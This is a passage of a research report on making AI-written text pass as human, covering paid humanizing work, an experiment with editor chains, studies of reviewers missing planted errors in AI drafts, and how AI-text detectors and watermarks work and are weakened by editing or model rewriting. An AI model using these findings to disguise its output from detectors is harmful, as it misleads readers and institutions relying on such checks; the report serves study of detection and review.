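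The true share could be higher, since people who hide their AI use from colleagues may not admit it in a survey either. The survey also measured openness about using AI in general, while the trust experiments mostly concern openness about a particular document. Someone can tell a manager "I use ChatGPT all the time" and still send a client an AI-written report with the signs of AI edited out.

The penalty for using AI and the openness about using it can both be real. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty nearly disappeared among people whose workplaces celebrate AI, and those people presumably also find it easier to be open. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Reif and her colleagues work, says the penalty can lead employees to hide their AI use. That seems likely for some employees, but the experiments measured judgments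 and intentions, not how many people edited a draft to hide its origin.

### Paid work making AI copy sound human

Some employers pay people to make AI text sound human. The best-known account comes from a copywriter who spoke to the BBC in June 2024 under the name Benjamin Miller. Landymore retells it in *Writer Alarmed When Company Fires His 60-Person Team*. In 2023 Miller worked with a team of about 60 writers. His manager first had an AI model turn headlines into outlines, which the team wrote up and Miller edited. Some months later the model was writing whole articles, and most of the writers lost their jobs. Miller's new task was to edit the model's text and, in the BBC's words, "make it sound more human".

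Miller said he mostly made the writing less awkward and cut "weirdly formal or over-enthusiastic language". The articles needed more editing than his human colleagues' work had, but he kept making the same kinds of edits and began to feel like the robot himself. Those edits may well have improved the articles, but Miller did not mention checking facts. After a few months the company fired him too. The best work he could find was at a firm that makes AI writing harder to detect.

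Another copywriter, Catrina Cowart, told the BBC that adding "the human touch" often meant deep changes to a piece for very little pay. Low pay could reduce checking, since a freelancer with a fixed fee per article earns less per hour with every source they look up. Neither Cowart nor Miller said this happened.

Companies seem to have continued hiring copywriters to fix AI mistakes or rework dull content. ProCopywriters' *How to make ChatGPT sound like a human* (2025) describes this as a growing trend, but the site promotes copywriters and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence of growth.

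### Motives other than concealment

The copywriters' clients had commercial reasons for wanting a different style. ProCopywriters warns that AI has trouble with a specific tone of voice, so a brand that relies on it ends up sounding like everyone else. A business that edits the style of its AI drafts for this reason might be happy to tell customers that it uses AI. The people who made AI-written vows and eulogies sound like themselves were also editing for style, and they might be just as open about using AI.

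Some people who write every word themselves also try not to sound like AI. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, collects reports of writers who have stopped using the word "delve" or the long dash because readers associate them with chatbots. Some students reportedly add mistakes or simplify their prose on purpose. They have some reason to, since university guidance quoted in the thesis treats work that is "atypically correct in grammar, usage, and editing" as a warning sign. Detectors also sometimes flag human writing, and an accusation can damage a person's reputation even if the accuser later withdraws it.

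These writers are trying to keep their own work from being mistaken for AI output. Their changes are not disguising edits as this report uses the term, because there is no AI origin to hide. But a teacher who compared a student's draft with the final essay and saw "delve" changed to "look" could easily take it as an attempt to hide AI use.

### Mezeklieva's chains of editors

Mezeklieva also ran an experiment in which every participant had to make AI-written text look human. It tested whether people could keep finding ways to do this while a model imitated their earlier edits.

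For the experiment, GPT-5.2, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words, each from only a headline. Mezeklieva then recruited adult native English speakers online and arranged 105 of them in 21 chains of five, one chain per article. The first person in a chain edited the original article, the second edited the first person's version, and so on. Mezeklieva replaced one other participant, who had made no changes but said that the edits worked.

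In the scenario given to participants, a professor would judge whether the text was human-written. Participants first read two example articles that showed how the AI supposedly wrote. In the first round, these were original articles from other chains. For later rounds, Mezeklieva gave GPT-5.2 the previous participant's edits and explanations and told it to produce the examples by applying the same strategies to other articles. If the previous person had replaced formal words with plain ones, for example, the new examples might also use plain words, and the next person would need another way to make the text stand out. The model followed instructions and examples without being retrained, which is a simplified version of how future models might pick up people's habits.

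Participants edited the article sentence by sentence and explained each change. They then answered yes or no to whether their version read more convincingly as human-written than the one they had received. A chain would stop after five people, or earlier if two in a row answered no, because Mezeklieva took that as a sign that they had run out of ideas.

No chain stopped early. Five participants, each in a different chain, answered no: one in the first round, one in the fourth and three in the fifth. Three of the five had made no changes. They had also spent an average of about 11 minutes on the task, against 22 for participants overall, so they may not have tried very hard. The three failures in the last round could mean that the task was getting harder, but three people are too few to tell.

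Nearly everyone answered yes, so the fact that all 21 chains reached the end adds little evidence of persistence. Five of the 105 participants answered no, or 1 in 21. If each participant had that same chance of answering no, regardless of what the previous person did, all 21 chains would still finish about 83 percent of the time.

The participants were also judging their own success. Of the 102 who changed anything, 100 said that their changes had worked. People who have just spent 20 minutes improving a text have a motive to think it is better, and no independent reader compared the versions. Mezeklieva recognises this and suggests a panel of outside judges, but defends the measure because the study was about what writers believe. The study does show that people kept finding changes that they thought looked human, but it is unknown whether those changes would have fooled the professor.

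#### The reasons participants gave

Many explanations were short and vague, such as "It seems more human". Others named a supposed habit of AI. One participant called overly perfect punctuation "a first giveaway", and another explained a change by saying AIs "don't make simple typos like this". Participants often said they had chosen simpler words, shortened sentences or removed examples.

Mezeklieva expected people to remove conspicuous words first and then turn to sentence structure. To test for such shifts, she turned each explanation into a list of numbers, as Baumler and colleagues did with their texts, but based on meaning instead of style. She then found the five main ways the lists differed. One ran from quick corrections ("Better word") to explanations of how the article should be organised.

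None of the five dimensions showed a steady change from the first round to the last. On three of them, explanations seemed to move one way and then back, which could mean that participants were reacting to the model's imitation. But this analysis was unplanned, and standard checks that penalise complexity favoured a simpler model with no reversal. Together, the five dimensions captured only 19 percent of the variation in the explanations. Who was editing mattered more than which chain they were in, so people may largely have relied on their existing ideas about AI writing.

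#### What happened to the texts

The clearest change was in *lexical diversity*, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. A simple measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, but it penalises long texts because they repeat more. Mezeklieva used a measure that depends less on length, called MTLD. A program reads through the text and updates the ratio after each word. When the ratio falls below 0.72, the program counts one segment and starts again. The score is then

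MTLD = total words / number of segments

averaged over a forward and a backward reading. In "The pilot helped the town and the library", the third "the" is the seventh word, but only five different words have appeared by then. The ratio is 5/7, or about 0.71, so the first segment ends there. A text that goes longer before repeating itself has fewer segments and a higher score.

For syntax, Mezeklieva measured the distance in words between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. A proofreading program counted errors in spelling, grammar, punctuation and capital letters.

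| Feature | Average change per round | Chance of a trend this strong if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Down 10.4 points | Below 0.1% |
| Distance between linked words | Almost none | No evidence of a trend |
| Errors per word | Up about 18% | 6.1% |

The percentages in the last column are adjusted for Mezeklieva's eight planned tests. Lexical diversity fell by about 42 points on average between the first and fifth rounds. Some chains started near 120 and others near 270, and those that started higher tended to fall faster. The decline also appeared when Mezeklieva combined all the texts from each round, so participants weren't each choosing a different set of simple words.

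The error rate rose to about 0.7 per 100 words by the second round and then levelled off. Some participants said they had added mistakes deliberately. The rise narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at most.

Mezeklieva offers two explanations for the narrower vocabulary. Participants may have believed that plain words seem human, or they may have found it quickest to swap a word for a simpler one. A third possibility is that any text loses variety when five people in a row edit it. The experiment had no comparison group that edited for clarity, and none that faced an unchanging model, so it can't separate these explanations. Mezeklieva proposes both comparisons for future work.

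#### Facts were not part of the task

The experiment can't show whether disguising AI text distracts people from checking it, because nobody asked the participants to check anything. They had no source material, and GPT-5.2 had written the articles from headlines alone. Mezeklieva chose news articles partly because factual prose would encourage participants to concentrate on language.

Even so, some edits changed what the articles claimed. One participant changed what had "fueled" a spectacle from advertisers to "domestic party scenes", explaining that such scenes "are the majority". Mezeklieva thinks the participant found the original misleading. The new claim may be better or worse, but the participant had nothing to check it against. Another wrote that they had kept the factual content and only made the tone more casual. The study didn't count how many edits changed a fact.

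### Signs people believe in and signs that work

Participants could only remove features they believed were signs of AI writing. Mezeklieva distinguishes the features that people associate with AI from those that actually differ between model text and human text. Several participants objected to overused words and a uniformly polished tone, both of which earlier studies have found to be more common in model text, but people are wrong about some other features.

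In one study that Mezeklieva reviews, people tried to tell whether a person or a model had written profiles for professional, dating and hospitality sites. They took "I" and mentions of family as evidence of a human writer, although language models produce these easily. They also associated grammatical errors with AI, whereas more recent studies have found that people think a text without errors is probably AI-written. Whether adding a typo makes a text look human therefore depends on what readers believe at the time.

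People can be very confident in these beliefs. In another experiment reviewed in the thesis, participants who got no feedback on their guesses made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Those who were told after each guess whether they were right became more accurate (65 percent versus 55) and better at judging their own accuracy. Most people who edit AI drafts get no such feedback. For example, a reviewer who removes "vibrant" from a council notice will rarely find out whether any reader would have noticed the word.

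The chains of editors may even have made the articles more like typical model output. Earlier studies found that model text as a whole has a less varied vocabulary than human text, and Mezeklieva's participants made the articles' vocabulary even less varied. But this is only one measure, and the earlier studies used older models. A plain article may also seem more human to a professor for reasons other than the variety of its vocabulary.

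The word "delve" shows how a sign of AI writing can become less reliable once people know about it. Its use in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500 percent between 2022 and 2024, after ChatGPT appeared. In early 2024 researchers and online commentators drew attention to the word, and its use in new abstracts then fell. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favoured but which had received less attention, kept becoming more common. Writers, or people editing their drafts, seem to have removed the word they had heard about and left the other, because both should have become less common if writers had simply stopped using AI.

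Newer models overuse "delve" less, which may explain part of the fall. But many people still associate the word with chatbots, so a reviewer who deletes it may reassure a suspicious reader without making the text much less like what current models write.

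## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

Reviewers miss many errors in AI drafts even when they aren't trying to disguise anything. Researchers can measure this by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many remain after review. Most of these experiments come from medicine. Reviewers in the experiments below had no instructions to hide where a text came from, so the results show how well people check when they aren't also spending time on disguise.

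### Doctors checking replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, including by drafting replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated such an inbox for 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending.

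Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the drafts. One got a drug's name wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor caught all four. Even so, 90 percent said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

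Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. An edit log would record these doctors' changes, much as it would record Reviewer A's changes to the library paragraph.

All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes, such as overlooking the ketoacidosis, when writing from scratch. They also knew that no real patient would receive the reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study of 10,679 replies to real patients, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and the same time replying. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits. That suggests more care than in the simulation,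 although they must have spent some of the extra reading time on the drafts themselves.

Errors in real drafts don't seem rare. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI replies with what doctors would write. The AI replies frequently included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

### Automation bias

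The usual explanation for such misses is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes it to people overlooking signs of an error or believing the system's judgment is better than their own. Hazra and colleagues point out that the bias can also make people overlook problems that the system missed.

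Training in how AI works doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six fictional cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the doctors who received the original recommendations. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

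The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI. It therefore shows that doctors didn't filter out the errors, but not that they would have done better alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

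Other studies find a weaker effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the other studies hired online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result. This is a good reason to be cautious about studies of online workers, but the radiologists and primary-care doctors were experts doing familiar work, and they still missed many errors.

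One small experiment found that experts coped well with faulty drafts. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three radiology-trained readers wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting from either a standard template or an AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Three readers are too few to rule out a harmful effect, and several of the researchers work for a radiology AI company. But the readers also had to examine each scan, so they had their own view of the evidence when they read the draft.

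#### Does fluent prose lower suspicion?

Polished text may make automation bias worse, because people take confident, well-formed sentences as a sign that the writer knows the subject. NEJM Clinician's summary of the Pakistani trial calls this a "fluency trap", but the trial didn't test it, because both groups read fluent ChatGPT text that differed only in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency plausible but says that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

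The mammogram results suggest that fluency isn't necessary for automation bias. The radiologists saw a suggested category on a standard scale, not an eloquent argument, and most of them still gave the wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong. Fluency could add to the effect, but a researcher would have to test the same false claim in both rough and polished prose to find out.

#### When a citation seems to support the answer

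Citations can also reassure a reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

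Overall, the system raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But how well they resisted bad advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported the advice.

| What the doctor did | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
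| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations. Some wrong answers may have been more believable regardless of their sources, or doctors who already favoured CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, these doctors had opened the sources and thought about them, which is more than many reviewers do. A reviewer who looked up "Harlan and Price (2023)" and found a real paper on library visitors could still be wrong about what it showed.

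### Which errors people miss

Some kinds of error are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

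| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but understanding and applying them was much harder than comparing two numbers. If the same holds for the library paragraph, a reviewer who had the door-counter figures in front of them would probably notice that 40 should be 14, but might not notice that the counter also records staff.

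Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggested figure. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent made no difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors in their study had become less careful because most drafts were sound. *Bias in the Loop* offers some evidence against this, since participants did equally well whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. But three suggestions may be too few to create a habit.

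#### What the draft leaves out

Errors are even harder for reviewers to catch when a draft omits something. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal work, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up the invented case, but nothing in the text points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer has to repeat the research to find it. The paper concludes that reviewing the output can't satisfy the lawyer's duty, "even in principle".

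That claim is too strong for short tasks where the reviewer has all the evidence. The doctors in the simulated inbox could have found the signs of ketoacidosis in the parent's message without further research, but only five of the 20 flagged the omission.

Lawyers and other court users also miss errors of commission that a search would expose. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, some of them from people without a lawyer, and the number was growing each year. Nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers removed before filing, so the count doesn't show how often reviewers catch them.

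In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), student and professional journalists used an AI tool to turn news articles into short videos. An editor found 15 major errors in the videos and attributed 11 of them to the AI. The journalists had accepted and filmed these errors, but there is again no count of the AI errors they removed first. They also kept some awkward AI phrases, such as "a little bird told me", so polishing the style doesn't seem to have distracted them from the errors.

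### What people say about their own effort

Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers how hard they think when they use generative AI at work, and collected 936 examples of such use. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), frequent users reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more scrutiny.

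The survey measures people's beliefs about their effort and didn't count errors in their work. Someone who reports less effort may have typed less but still checked the output. The link with confidence is more convincing because *Bias in the Loop* found something similar in people's behaviour. About half of its participants had answered questions about AI a week before the task, and those with favourable attitudes missed more errors.

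### A simple model of checking time

If reviewers already miss this many errors, they could miss more when they spend part of their time hiding that AI wrote the draft. How many more depends on how long checking takes.

Suppose a reviewer has T minutes for a draft that contains n claims, and each claim takes c minutes to check. The reviewer spends a share s of the time on wording. That leaves (1 − s)T minutes for checking, which is enough for (1 − s)T/c claims. Dividing by n gives the share of the claims that the reviewer can reach, up to a maximum of 1. If the reviewer recognises a false claim with probability d after checking it, then on average

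share of errors caught = d · min[ 1, (1 − s)T / (nc) ]

In a hypothetical example, a draft has ten claims that each take three minutes to check, and the reviewer recognises 90 percent of the false claims they check. Checking all ten would take 30 minutes.

| Share of time spent on wording | Errors caught in 20 minutes | Errors caught in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| A quarter | 45% | 90% |
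| Half | 30% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 15% | 45% |

A reviewer with 20 minutes catches fewer errors for every minute spent on wording. A reviewer with an hour can spend up to half of it on wording without catching fewer errors. Wording edits don't reduce the number of errors caught as long as s, the share of time spent on them, is no more than 1 − nc/T. The reviewer's motive isn't in the formula, so half an hour of disguising edits has the same effect on errors caught as half an hour of style edits. With a humanizer, s would be close to zero.

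Checking a claim may take longer than three minutes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed more than seven minutes on average just to read and absorb a simulated patient record. A standard appointment with an English family doctor lasts ten minutes, so checking a summary against the original record could use up most of it.

AI can also make checking faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that tells a reviewer whether a debt-collection case meets each legal requirement and cites the relevant documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the tool were 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement. On requirements that took a lot of searching, they made up to 62 percent fewer errors. The tool lowered c by showing the students where to look. Courts could use the help, because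 human review without it wasn't reliable either. The paper also reports an audit of 188 judgments, 4 percent of which had defects serious enough that the court should never have granted them.

The model treats d as fixed, although Beck's participants caught 82 percent of one kind of error and 31 percent of another. It also assumes that reviewers spend all their remaining time checking, but the doctors who sent faulty drafts unedited let errors through even though they had spent no time on rewording. So the formula is better for estimating what a diligent reviewer could catch than for predicting what a typical reviewer will catch.

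Evidence on whether time pressure matters is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgment to an incorrect one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though the experts' estimates seemed to be further off under pressure. But each image required only one estimate, so the experts couldn't run out of time before reaching the last claim, as a reviewer might when looking up ten facts in a report one by one.

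### Does rewording help people notice errors?

The best objection to the model is that reviewers also read closely when they edit wording. The medical students in the eye-tracking experiments lingered on false statements when they read for comprehension.

The model can include this. Suppose the reviewer spends half of the 20 minutes rewriting the whole draft and has a chance r of noticing each error while doing so. Separate checking still catches 30 percent of the errors. If the two are independent, then

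share of errors caught = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − 0.3)

When r is about 0.43, this reaches the 60 percent that checking alone would achieve. With these invented numbers, rewriting would have to expose more than about 43 percent of errors to be worth the time as a way of checking.

The closest evidence on how many errors people notice while rewording comes from translation. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of social media posts and medical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors. Six translators worked without help, and the rest saw highlights on words that might be wrong. All 24 had the English original next to the translation.

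| Planted error | Fixed without highlights | Fixed with highlights (range across three types) |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | 100% | 50–100% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Missing "not" or similar | 50% | 33–50% |
| Swapped numbers | 17% | 33–67% |
| Wrong acronym (average of four) | 4% | 29–46% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

Without highlights, professionals who worked through a text sentence by sentence, with the source in view, left more than half of the errors in place. The 44 percent they fixed is close to the 43 percent in the model, but that means little because the model's numbers are invented. A council officer rewording the library paragraph would probably notice fewer errors than the translators did, since nothing in the sentence about evening visits suggests that 40 percent is wrong. Close reading should work better on claims that contradict each other or conflict with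 something the reviewer already knows.

The highlights raised the share of errors fixed by 16 to 19 percentage points, even though the translators were already reading closely. Where people look therefore seems to matter as well as how carefully they read. A reviewer checking for signs of AI writing looks at words like "pivotal", which are rarely where the factual error is. Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which is another reason to be careful with self-reports.

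Warnings about accuracy can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on the judgments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

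*QE4PE* can't settle whether trying to disguise a draft helps or harms checking, because all the translators had the same goal of producing a good translation, which includes an accurate one. Someone who wants to disguise a draft can succeed without caring whether it is true. Settling the question would take an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers either to disguise a draft or to check its accuracy, and that experiment still seems to be missing.

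Such an experiment could use a draft with ten claims, several of them false, and a folder of sources. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to verify the draft, make it pass as human-written, improve its style, or just read and approve it. The style group is necessary because any harm from disguising the draft might come from rewording it for any reason. The group that only reads would test the objection that rewording helps reviewers catch errors. If it does, reviewers who disguise the draft should catch more errors than those who only read it. Another group could both verify and disguise the draft, as many reviewers presumably do.

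Half of each group would have 20 minutes and the other half unlimited time. If lost time is the main problem, then under the 20-minute limit, reviewers who both disguise and verify the draft should miss more errors than those who only verify it, but with unlimited time the two groups should do about equally well. If reviewers who do both still miss more with unlimited time, disguising the draft must be affecting how they read. The researchers should also record which sources reviewers open, since a reviewer can delete a false claim for style without learning that it is false.

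A large effect would be easy to detect. If each reviewer saw one false claim, about 40 reviewers per group would usually be enough to confirm a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 30 percent. Confirming a fall from 60 to 50 percent would take about 385 per group, which is feasible for a study that recruits online, as Beck and colleagues did.

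## How detectors judge edited text

In an experiment by Hazra and colleagues, the detector Pangram still recognised about four in five AI-written abstracts after people edited them. Whether editing changes a detector's result depends on what the detector measures, how long the text is and how strong the evidence must be before it flags a text.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

The probabilities that a language model uses to choose its own words can also measure how predictable someone else's text is. The simplest detectors, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), average the logarithms of these probabilities:

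score = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A detector can score a text by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to each word after reading the words before it. A higher score means a more predictable text, which counts as evidence that AI wrote it. For example, if the model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is −1.07. If an editor replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 0.01, the score falls to −2.07.

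This method needs no training examples, but people also write predictable sentences, especially in plain or formal prose. Binoculars, a more refined detector, uses two language models to adjust for subjects that lead to more predictable text.

*Raidar* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024) used edit distance to measure how much a language model changed each text when asked to rewrite it. The model tended to change AI text less than human text, probably because AI text already resembled what the model would have written.

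### Learning from examples

Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram use trained classifiers. Developers collect texts they know to be human or AI, label them, and adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels. Pangram's developers also have a language model write a close counterpart to each human text. Otherwise the classifier might learn to recognise the subjects chatbots often write about instead of their style.

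General-purpose chatbots can now do the same job without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models a text and asked who had written the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55 percent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A chatbot can also quote the passages behind its verdict, while most detectors give only a label and a score.

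### Testing for a watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the AI company builds into the text as the model writes. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word. The model then picks green words more often than it otherwise would. Readers see nothing unusual, but software that applies the same rule can count the green words.

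If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the words in an unmarked text should be green. For a text of T words, of which g are green, the test measures how far the count is from that expectation:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text with 140 green words out of 200 has a z-score of 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. A 20-word text with 14 green words has the same proportion, 70 percent, but at least that many would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Editing weakens the pattern gradually, because the words a person adds are green only by chance.

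A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since the model may not add one. In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the code requires an invisible watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), even though detection is less reliable for text than for other media. The code requires no watermark for shorter texts, so the 120-word library paragraph would probably not need one.

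Text inside a Word or PDF file must also carry digitally signed information about its origin. For free-form text, companies may for now restrict the detection tool to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, so a councillor who wanted to test the library paragraph might be unable to use it. The duty to mark text covers AI rewrites that change a text's style and meaning, but not edits that only correct spelling or grammar.

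### False positives and false negatives

A detector can make two kinds of mistake:

false positive rate = human texts flagged as AI / all human texts

false negative rate = AI texts passed as human / all AI texts

Most detectors produce a score and flag any text above a threshold. Raising the threshold protects human writers but lets more AI text through.

A low false positive rate doesn't always mean a flag is likely to be right. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 5 percent, and 100 of 1,000 reports are AI-written. It flags 95 AI reports and 9 human ones, so about 9 percent of its flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports are AI-written, about half of its flags are wrong.

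For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four language models write matching passages, then tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source detector, RoBERTa. The table shows the results when each detector flagged texts that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

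| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed (range across four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little AI text because it flagged almost everything. A score of 0.5 also means different things on different detectors. OriginalityAI missed less than 5 percent in every genre when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each one. But they chose these thresholds using the same passages they tested, so the results are probably better than a new user would get.

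Later tests also found few false positives. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), although a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1 percent. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, tested 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both also caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts.

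Detectors do much worse when a model has rewritten a person's text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models condense human-written abstracts into key points and expand those points back into abstracts. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5 to 79.8 percent of the rewritten ones, depending on the model. Pangram has since retired that version, and Desai and colleagues didn't score the newer one on rewritten human text because Pangram and their test collections differ on how much rewriting makes a text count as AI-written.

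Companies' own figures rarely show this weakness. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists accuracy claims of 99.98 percent for Pangram and 99.39 percent for GPTZero. Those figures may be right for the texts the companies tested, but measuring accuracy on edited reports requires testing edited reports.

#### Short texts

Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words. GPTZero missed up to 20 percent of AI-written restaurant reviews and Pangram up to 7 percent, depending on which model wrote them. They wrongly flagged 3.3 and 2.5 percent of human-written reviews, respectively. Both missed a larger share of the short news passages from some models, but there seem to have been only nine of these per model.

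Even these results may be too favourable. One of the published examples of short AI text is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism. Any reader would recognise it as a chatbot's work, so if the sample contains many such refusals, the results make short texts seem easier to classify than they are.

#### Non-native writers

Early detectors often flagged people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but hardly any by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged were more predictable than the rest, which suggests that limited vocabulary was part of the problem. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, later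 reported that its tool treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

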